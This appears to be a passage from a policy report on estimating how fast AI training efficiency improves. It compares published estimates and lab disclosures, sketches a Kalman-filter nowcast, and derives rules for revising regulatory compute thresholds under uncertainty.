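Here k is the capability gained from more compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

g = e^(Δb/k)

With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, g is about 6.

The method first measures how much better models get at fixed compute, then converts this into compute saved at fixed capability. Most of the uncertainty is in the conversion. The value of k comes from twelve models, four in each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because few developers release several sizes of a model trained the same way. Estimates of k range from 0.12 to 0.20. For an improvement of 0.3 units a year, k = 0.20 gives a g of 4.5 and k = 0.12 gives 12. In the full analysis, two generations of Llama gave g values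 of 5 and 4, the newest gave 20, and the overall range was 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the newest generation's result but had no strong reason to drop it.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Following the most capable models at each date gives 6, while following the models with the best methods (the highest b) gives 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The paper's checks mostly support the capability scale. The scale ranks recent models much as users would, and it closely tracks (R² = 0.85) a separate measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, produced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But k could be wrong even if the capability scale were perfect. The method also assumes that g is the same at all scales, because there were too few data to test this.

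### The sixtyfold estimate

Published estimates of how fast AI training efficiency improves range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. The highest estimate comes from a December 2025 analysis that used a much simpler method. For each level of a ten-benchmark average, its author identified the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line through these models gives the rate at which the required compute fell.

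The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, so the delay was only about three months. The weighted average across levels was 57-fold a year, which the author rounded to 60, and the median was 16-fold.

A critic objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believed that their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, and a model like that is easy to match with less compute. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the objection had been wrong as stated.

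A more serious problem is that the results for single levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A line through two or three records can be very steep if the first model was inefficient or if someone misjudged the compute of the last one. The author's best guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The analysis also differs in measuring how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with an existing one. Such a model may have learned from the outputs of a larger model (distillation), and its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which shifts compute from training to use. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the tests.

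Which of these gains should count depends on the question. A researcher judging how fast the best methods are improving would want to exclude distillation. A regulator who wants to know how little compute it takes to reproduce a known dangerous ability should include it, because a developer trying to stay below a threshold would use it. Tuning to the tests is the only gain irrelevant to both, since it raises scores without adding ability.

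### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Period | Delay after last data | What stays fixed | Annual factor g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012–2019 | months | accuracy on images | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 2012–2023 | months | loss on text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025 | 2012–2023 | about 2 years | loss on text, with scale-dependent gains | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
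| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | up to 2025 | weeks or months | capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Catch-up analysis, December 2025 | 2023–2025 | 3 months | average of ten benchmarks | 16 or 57 | 2–200 |

The ranges are of different kinds. The March 2024 range is a statistical interval, the November 2025 range shows the effect of changing a single assumption, and the last is one person's judgment.

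These differences are too large for a regulator to ignore. If the last reliable estimate is 18 months old, an uncorrected threshold is too high by a factor of 3 at g = 2.1 and by a factor of about 430 at g = 57. The compute needed for a given ability falls a thousandfold in about nine years at g = 2.1 and in less than two years at g = 57.

New data explain some of the increase down the table, because only the last two estimates cover the years after 2023. Progress itself may have sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the most capable models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, that speed-up includes the effect of more compute, so it isn't a measure of efficiency. The test for speed-ups is also unreliable, since it falsely detected one an average of 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none.

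The definitions also changed. The first three estimates hold accuracy or loss fixed and leave out most of what later training adds. The last two hold benchmark performance fixed, so they also count improvements in later training. Even with the same data and definition, changing the averaging method moves the catch-up figure from 16 to 57.

### When the compute figures are wrong

Researchers who estimate efficiency from other people's models need to know how much compute went into training them, and for the leading companies' models they usually have to guess. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote on December 4, 2026, that their guesses for Claude had typically been too high. The company disclosed the same day that most of its models that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家 reported that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI ability and that some had used far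 less compute than the 10^26 threshold.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Most outside estimates count only pretraining, so they were even further off when compared on the same basis.

Whether such a correction raises or lowers an efficiency estimate depends on which end of the comparison it affects. Suppose outsiders believe that a certain ability took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. Here is what happens if some of their figures were 2.5 times too high:

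| Figure that was too high | True compute, 2024 | True compute, 2026 | Efficiency gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2026 only | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Both | 4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2024 only | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Anthropic's disclosure concerns models from 2026, so taken alone it raises estimates of progress up to 2026. It will lower estimates of progress from 2026 onward, because a later model saves less compute if the model it matches needed less. If outsiders overestimated the compute used by older models by the same factor, the estimated rate of progress up to 2026 doesn't change.

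The benchmark method is affected in the same way. If a model used 2.5 times less compute than estimated, its b rises by 0.168 × ln 2.5, or about 0.15 units, which equals about six months of progress at the estimated rate. None of the published estimates in the earlier table includes models from 2026, so the disclosure doesn't change them directly, but it suggests that they may contain similar errors.

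Missing figures can distort an estimate as much as wrong ones. In the catch-up analysis, Grok 3 counted as the first model to reach one of the levels, partly because OpenAI's o1 had no usable compute estimate. The author acknowledged that o1 would have come first and had plausibly used less compute. A lower starting point would have made the later fall in compute look less steep. More disclosure about older closed models could therefore lower the sixtyfold figure, while disclosure about recent models raises estimates of progress to date.

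### News, noise or redefinition

Only two pairs of efficiency estimates measure nearly the same thing over nearly the same period, as the figures behind a GDP revision do.

For image classification, Hernandez and Brown estimated that training efficiency doubled every 16 months. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical method and got 9 months, which raises the annual growth factor, g, from about 1.7 to 2.5. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports an interval of 4 to 25 months for the second estimate, which includes the first estimate, so the two results may differ only by chance.

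The other pair comes from two versions of one paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Tadepalli quotes a total gain of 6,930-fold from an earlier version, while the version revised in late 2026 gives 3,360-fold for the same years. The total fell by about half, though g fell only from 2.2 to 2.1.

Both pairs of figures look more like noise than news, because the later figures came from different measurements of the same past rather than from later events. Forecasters can use noise only if its direction is predictable, but one of these revisions went up and the other went down.

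The larger jumps in the table come mainly from changes in definition. Letting the gain depend on scale, or counting improvements in later training, changes what the number measures, much as the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed what GDP measures when it began to count software as investment. A regulator should decide in advance which definition the rule uses and keep the old series going when researchers adopt a new one, because studying past revisions can't prepare it for such a change.

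Anthropic's disclosure is harder to classify as news or noise. It resembles news because it surprised outsiders, but it also resembles noise because it corrected an error in measuring something the company already knew. If public estimates of Claude's compute are typically too high, the error is partly predictable and outsiders should lower their next estimate. They have less reason to lower their estimates for other companies, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as IT之家 reported.

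Two pairs of estimates are far too few to separate news from noise statistically, since even Mankiw and Shapiro's 27 quarters were barely enough. Researchers also have no later figure for training efficiency that they could treat as final. They can't tell from the record whether efficiency has really grown faster since 2023, because the period and the definition changed together.

### How much depends on the rate

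Tadepalli examines whether AI could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI research keeps accelerating without additional chips or human researchers because AI does more and more of it. In the model, this requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, and to become efficient quickly enough for the same chips to do ever more research.

The second condition is that efficiency must grow faster than research effort has been growing, since new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at the leading companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Pooling four estimates of efficiency growth gives a central rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The central rate is just above the 2.4-fold threshold, but the range extends well below and above it.

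Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from their ranges, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Tadepalli cautions that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

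This model mainly concerns the efficiency of running trained models rather than training them. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on a study of falling prices for open models, which implies an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three inputs are estimates of training efficiency, which Tadepalli uses as a cross-check because the price study covers few models and a short period.

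The pooled rate also depends on how the gain is defined. Tadepalli uses only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' estimated gain that doesn't depend on scale, which is about 1.1-fold a year, rather than the full 2.1-fold. Using the full gain would raise the pooled rate and move it further above the dividing line, without any new evidence about how fast AI is improving.

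## What would a nowcast of present AI efficiency look like?

Published estimates of training efficiency are averages over past years. A regulator who wanted a current figure would have to extrapolate one to the present and correct it with newer but less direct evidence, much as the Atlanta Fed does for GDP. The design below is only a sketch of how a regulator could apply central banks' methods to AI.

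### The two latent variables

The main latent variable is the base-10 logarithm of training efficiency, written aₜ for month t. It is 0 at the reference date and rises by 1 each time the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold. Taking the logarithm turns multiplicative efficiency gains into additive ones, which a Kalman filter can handle. An error of 0.30 in aₜ is a factor of about 2 at any level of efficiency.

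The second latent variable is the growth rate vₜ, in the same units per year. A v of 0.48 means that efficiency triples each year, and 0.78 means that it grows sixfold. Two state equations describe how the variables change:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁/12 + uₜ

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Each month efficiency grows by a twelfth of the annual rate, plus a shock u. A large u is a one-off jump, such as when a company puts several years of improvements into one model. A second shock, w, changes the growth rate itself, so its effect on efficiency keeps accumulating.

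The observation equation links each indicator i to efficiency:

reading published in month t = cᵢ + λᵢ × (a in month t − dᵢ) + ξᵢₜ

Here dᵢ is the delay and cᵢ is a constant bias. As in the factor models, λᵢ is the loading and ξᵢₜ is the noise. A constant bias cancels out when the nowcaster looks at changes, but an error in the loading remains. If an indicator grows half as fast as efficiency and the nowcaster assumes λᵢ is 1, the error gets bigger every year.

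The nowcaster also has to specify which capability to hold fixed and at what scale of training. For a threshold meant to keep covering a dangerous ability, a sensible choice is the least compute a developer would need to match a named model today, after accounting for gains from later training and from copying larger models.

### Prices at fixed performance

Prices respond fastest. When a cheaper new model matches an older one's test scores, the price of that performance falls on the day the new model goes on sale. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built an index from such prices in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper from May. They use the lowest price each week in each performance tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They chain the monthly price changes and include a new tier only from the month after it appears, so the arrival of an expensive top model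 doesn't raise the index.

The price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by about 97 percent, or 35-fold, a year. But models' answers to test questions became about 2.2 times longer each year. After adjusting for that, Korinek and McKelvey find that the price fell by 94 percent, or about 16-fold, a year.

Better chips explain a little of the 16-fold gain. The paper estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by about 144 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing capacity grew by about 213 percent. A dollar therefore bought about 1.28 times as much compute each year, leaving a roughly 12-fold gain from other causes. That is far above the 3.2-fold gain that Tadepalli took from another study of prices. The 16-fold figure also assumes that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same, since a price war would look like technical progress.

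A bigger problem is that prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. A developer can train a small model for unusually long so that it is cheap to run, which lowers prices but uses more training compute. For training, Korinek and McKelvey instead take the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from models released up to 2023 and apply it to 2024 and 2025. They had little else to use, but a nowcast is supposed to improve on this kind of extrapolation.

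### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a capability index that uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A new model can get a score as soon as it has results on a few of the index's benchmarks.

The scores are fairly noisy. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses an Epoch trend for comparison, in which the best score has been rising by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans about five months of progress.

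The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML, followed a single linear trend. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not been training models for these conditions. If so, the index partly measures which tasks developers have chosen to train for. Good tests are also getting harder to make, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

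### Open models with known compute

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters and often the amount of training text, so outsiders can calculate the training compute instead of guessing it. Researchers can also retrain models from published recipes, which gives the cleanest measurements of efficiency.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

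The largest of these runs used a millionth of the EU's compute threshold, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. They also argue that the main achievement of model research was to make very large runs possible, and small runs can't show that. Their figure leaves out any methods that companies keep secret, as well as reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards for good answers.

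Open models also show how much progress happens after pretraining. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's Epoch score from its release date and the pretraining loss of its base model. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35 to 75 percent) did not appear in the loss. A nowcaster could use that share as a first guess at the loading for indicators based on loss, although Ivanov doubts that it applies to the leading closed models.

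### Training contests

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. One track starts from a model with 124 million parameters and sets a target loss of 3.28. Because the chips and the target stay the same, each new record measures efficiency directly and almost immediately. Compute use has fallen roughly in proportion to training time.

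It is hard to infer from such a record how efficient models thousands of times larger are, since gains can depend on scale. Entrants can also borrow from published research, so a record may reflect an idea that the leading companies have used for years. The contest can show that public methods are still improving, but a nowcaster has no good way to set its loading.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure of progress.

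The table gives some of the values, on a scale where zero would be perfect prediction. The first two and the last are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which also gives scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
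| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | – |

Two days later, the evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, and the analysis discusses what further data would help explain the change.

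There are several reasons for caution about the sevenfold figure. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for that. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so their loss would fall faster on code than on other text. Ivanov tested this with open models and got much the same results from code, web pages and mixed text.

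The size of the speedup also depends on the baseline. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, it fell by 0.23 in about four years, an average of roughly 0.06 a year. The rate since February 2026 is less than three times that average.

A long stall followed by catching up would produce this pattern. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that this happened at OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then have drawn on its unused computing capacity in a few quick steps. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. In the state equations, the catch-up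 would be a large u, with no lasting change in growth.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic answered on December 4 with its own loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

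Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it can't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show an even larger gap, 22 points at nearly equal loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

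### Why loss and capability don't reveal efficiency

Neither company published the compute behind each point on its curve, and without it the curves don't give an efficiency figure. Loss and capability both depend on effective compute, which in logarithms is the sum of training compute and efficiency:

reading = m + h × (log₁₀ of training compute + a) + noise

The constant m sets the scale, and h is the change in the reading when effective compute grows tenfold. A lower loss could come from more compute, better methods or both. To work out a, an outsider needs to know the compute and h.

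METR's figure of 0.156 a year shows how much this matters. The table gives the annual efficiency gain it would imply under invented assumptions about the other two numbers:

| Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Efficiency gain if compute grew fourfold | Efficiency gain if compute grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 22-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 1.1-fold |

The same curve is therefore consistent with record growth in efficiency and with almost none.

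Assuming that compute grows at its usual rate is also risky. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. Anyone who had assumed the usual increase would have credited compute with gains that came from better methods.

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP helps only a little, because it gives an upper limit rather than a value for each model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, among other things. But the most useful disclosure for a nowcast would be the training compute and loss of each model, along with a few smaller models trained the same way to show h.

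### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator with access to a company's internal data could see both compute and capability. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

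Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and disclose the redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organizations who had seen all of it were very uncertain how to put it together.

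A regulator could still include METR's conclusion as an indicator, but would have to guess its noise variance. The conclusion is also about capability, so it has the same problem as the loss curves unless METR or Anthropic says how much compute grew.

The public evidence on Anthropic can also be read in several ways. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that the speed-up on Anthropic's index depends on where one puts the break in the trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. Moving the break to the next model, Opus 4.6, raises the later rate to 67.4 points a year and the speed-up to 4.28 times. That higher figure depends heavily on a jump of about 8 points in two months, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview.

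dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might then come from large-scale reinforcement learning that it adopted later than OpenAI, and not from AI doing more of the research. The explanations predict different futures, because growth may keep rising if AI is speeding up research, but a change of training method might raise it only once.

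A nowcast should give little weight to self-reported speed-ups. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about risk. The problems included the sample size, the question framing, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### The indicators together

| Indicator | Delay | Noise | Main bias as a measure of training efficiency | Latest reading |
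|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices at fixed performance | days for prices, months for an index | moderate | measures the cost of running models | 16-fold a year |
| Retrained public recipes | about a year | moderate | small runs, no later training | 1.9-fold a year |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | weeks | about five months of progress for one model | includes growth in compute | 16.6 points a year |
| Training contests | days | low | very small models | – |
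| Developers' loss curves | irregular | unknown, small test set | includes growth in compute, omits later training | loss falls by 0.156 a year |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | weeks | unknown, evidence redacted | includes growth in compute | twice the earlier pace |

Only prices and retraining give an annual efficiency factor. In log10 units, prices imply growth of about 1.20 a year and retraining about 0.27. If a nowcaster assigned each an independent error of 0.30 and combined them, the result would be about 0.74 with a stated error of 0.21, although both readings lie more than two such errors away from it. The filter reduces random noise, but these indicators differ because they measure different things. The nowcaster has to correct the biases and loadings before combining them, or leave out an indicator that can't be corrected.

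### A worked update

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Set last year's estimate of log10 efficiency to 0, with a typical error of 0.15. Let the growth rate be 0.60 a year, or about fourfold, with a typical error of 0.20. If the two errors are independent, the nowcast for today is

0 + 0.60 = 0.60, with an error of √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25

Now a developer discloses that it has matched a year-old model with about a sixth of the compute. That implies a value of 0.80. The two models may not be exactly equal, and the older one's compute may be partly a guess, so the nowcaster assigns the disclosure an error of 0.30, or a factor of 2. The variances are the squares of the errors:

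gain = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.09) = 0.41

new nowcast = 0.60 + 0.41 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.68

new error = √((1 − 0.41) × 0.0625) = 0.19

After the disclosure, the estimate of current efficiency rises from 4.0 to about 4.8 times last year's estimate. The range within one typical error in either direction narrows from 2.2 to 7.1 times to 3.1 to 7.5 times.

The disclosure reduces the nowcast's error, but halving the growth error from 0.20 to 0.10 would have reduced it slightly more, to 0.18, without any disclosure.

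The calculation also assumes that the disclosure's error is unrelated to the nowcast's, which may well be false because both could rely on the same guess about the older model's compute. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the disclosure drops to 0.32 and the error falls only from 0.25 to 0.23.

### When growth suddenly changes

A model fitted to a steady trend can fail badly when the trend breaks. Suppose efficiency has long grown by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year (2.5-fold) and then starts growing by 0.80 (6.3-fold). The nowcaster gets one reading every six months, with an error of 0.30 orders of magnitude.

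The simpler of two possible models keeps the growth rate fixed at 0.40 and allows only for small one-off jumps in efficiency, typically 0.05 every six months. The more flexible model also lets the annual growth rate change, typically by 0.10 every six months. The table shows how far each nowcast falls short on average:

| Time since the acceleration | Fixed growth rate | Changing growth rate |
|---|---|---|
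| 1 year | 2.1 times too low | 1.4 times too low |
| 2 years | 3.4 times too low | 1.4 times too low |
| 3 years | 5.0 times too low | 1.2 times too low |

With a fixed growth rate, the gain is only 0.15. That low weight on noisy readings was right in the calm years before the break. After the break, each reading is above the prediction, and the filter treats most of the difference as noise. The stated error stays at 0.12, or a factor of 1.3, so a regulator would have no warning from the model that its estimate was off by a factor of 5. The New York Fed's range for the second quarter of 2020 was too narrow for a similar reason.

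After repeated surprises, the flexible model raises its growth rate as well as its level, so it lags at first but then catches up. But its stated error is 0.20, or a factor of 1.6, even when nothing unusual is happening. Its gain of 0.45 also makes it follow bad readings more closely, so a reading that is 0.30 too high moves the nowcast up by 0.14 instead of 0.05. If no reading arrives for a year, its stated error grows to 0.36, a factor of 2.3, compared with 0.14 for the simpler model.

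After a single surprising reading, even the flexible model can't distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth. Outsiders have the same problem with OpenAI's loss curve. If gw is right about the backlog, growth should slow again once OpenAI has used it up, while a lasting acceleration would keep producing surprises in the same direction. Published loss and compute figures for two or three more models would do more to settle the question than a better fit to the existing points.

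The nowcaster has to choose how much the growth rate can change, with very little data to estimate it from. Orphanides and Williams found that central banks lose more by underestimating their errors than by overestimating them. If the same holds for AI efficiency, the nowcaster should let the growth rate vary more than it appeared to in the calm years and accept the wider range that results.

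## How could a compute threshold allow for later revisions?

The closest published plan for revising a compute threshold is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. It proposes that regulators review the AI Act's threshold twice a year, publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, and keep an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. There seems to be no published proposal that starts from a nowcast of efficiency and its stated error. The rules below are therefore adapted from monetary policy, and no regulator has tried them.

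Suppose a regulator set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP a year ago and wants it to keep covering models with the same abilities. The worked update in the previous section put log10 efficiency 0.68 above last year's estimate, with a typical error of 0.19.

### The old estimate and the nowcast

The simplest rule is to use the last published estimate. That estimate is a year old and equals 0, so the threshold stays at 10^25. If the nowcast is right, this is 4.8 times too high. If the nowcast's error follows a normal distribution, the chance that 10^25 is still low enough is well under one in a thousand. The rule is attractive because other researchers have had time to check a published estimate and nobody can accuse the regulator of guessing, but the estimate they checked is of last year's efficiency.

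Using the nowcast instead gives

threshold = 10^(25 − 0.68) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This threshold is as likely to be too high as too low, and a typical error in either direction is a factor of about 1.5. If both mistakes are equally bad, the size of the typical error doesn't affect the choice of threshold, as under certainty equivalence.

### Allowing for unequal costs

A threshold that is too high lets developers train dangerous models without oversight, while one that is too low covers harmless models. Suppose the loss is H for each order of magnitude the threshold is too high and L for each order of magnitude it is too low. Let x be the value of log10 efficiency that the regulator uses, and F(x) the probability that the true value is below x.

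Raising x slightly lowers the threshold. With probability 1 − F(x), the threshold was still too high, and each unit of the change saves H. With probability F(x), it was already too low, and each unit costs L. The regulator should keep raising x until the two balance:

H × (1 − F(x)) = L × F(x)

F(x) = H / (H + L)

The best x is therefore the H/(H + L) quantile of efficiency. If a threshold that is too high costs nine times as much, this is the 90 percent quantile, which for a normal distribution lies 1.28 errors above the average:

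x = 0.68 + 1.28 × 0.19 = 0.92

threshold = 10^(25 − 0.92) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table shows how the answer changes with the costs, and with a nowcast that is half as precise:

| Cost of too high against too low | Quantile | Threshold if the error is 0.19 | Threshold if the error is 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
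| 3 to 1 | 75% | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 7.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^23 |

If a threshold set one order of magnitude too low counts as a loss of 1, and one set equally far too high counts as 9, the average loss is 0.33 with the cautious threshold, 0.76 with the plain nowcast and 6.1 with last year's estimate. Most of the reduction from 6.1 comes from using a current estimate. If both errors are equally bad, the cautious threshold is the worse choice, with an average loss of 0.26 against 0.15 for the plain nowcast.

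Efficiency data can't determine how much worse it is to set the threshold too high than too low. That is a political judgment, and a legislature could make it openly by requiring, say, a 90 percent chance that the threshold is low enough. The agency would then only have to estimate efficiency and the likely error in that estimate.

A safety margin also changes developers' incentive to disclose their efficiency. In the worked update, a developer's disclosure raised the nowcast from 0.60 to 0.68 and cut its error from 0.25 to 0.19. Under the plain nowcast rule, that lowers the threshold from 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^24, which gives developers a reason not to disclose. Under the 9-to-1 rule, the threshold stays at 1.2 × 10^24 because the smaller margin offsets the higher estimate, and a disclosure that only confirmed the existing estimate would raise it.

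### When nobody knows which abilities are dangerous

These calculations assume that 10^25 was the right figure a year ago. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Suppose the regulator thinks the original figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 10, or 1.0 in log10 units. The combined error is √(0.19² + 1.0²) = 1.02, and the 9-to-1 rule gives a threshold of about 10^23. Perfect knowledge of efficiency would raise that threshold by only about 5 percent. This regulator would gain more from studying which models are dangerous than from improving the nowcast.

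MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance and says the driver should brake hard, whereas Powell's driver only slowed down. A central bank that sets the wrong interest rate can change it at the next meeting, but a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once trained. If the mistake is irreversible, H is much larger than L, and MIRI's caution follows from the same formula.

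But the formula becomes less useful as the ratio grows. At 999 to 1, the regulator needs the 99.9th percentile, which depends on how likely very large surprises are. A handful of past estimates can't show that, and the normal distribution is only a convenient guess. The regulator is then choosing which worst case to take seriously, as in robust control.

### Adjusting the old threshold by the change

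A regulator can also adapt the difference rules of monetary policy by dividing the old threshold by the measured growth in efficiency since it was set. Suppose the regulator's index always reads 0.30 too high, so it read 0.30 last year, when the true value was 0, and reads 0.98 now. Using the full reading gives a threshold of 1.0 × 10^24, half the correct value. Using the change, 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, gives the correct 2.1 × 10^24. This error would arise if outsiders always estimated the compute of the newest models at half its true value. Overestimating it by a constant factor would make the index read too low, and that error would also cancel.

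An error in the growth rate is dangerous because it can accumulate. If the index underestimates growth by 0.10 orders of magnitude every year, the threshold will be 1.3 times too high after one year, 2 times after three and 3.2 times after five. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of a factor of 1.7 after five years. But an index that omits gains from later training, for example, will underestimate growth every year, and its errors will add up as they did in the US payroll figures before the 2025 benchmark.

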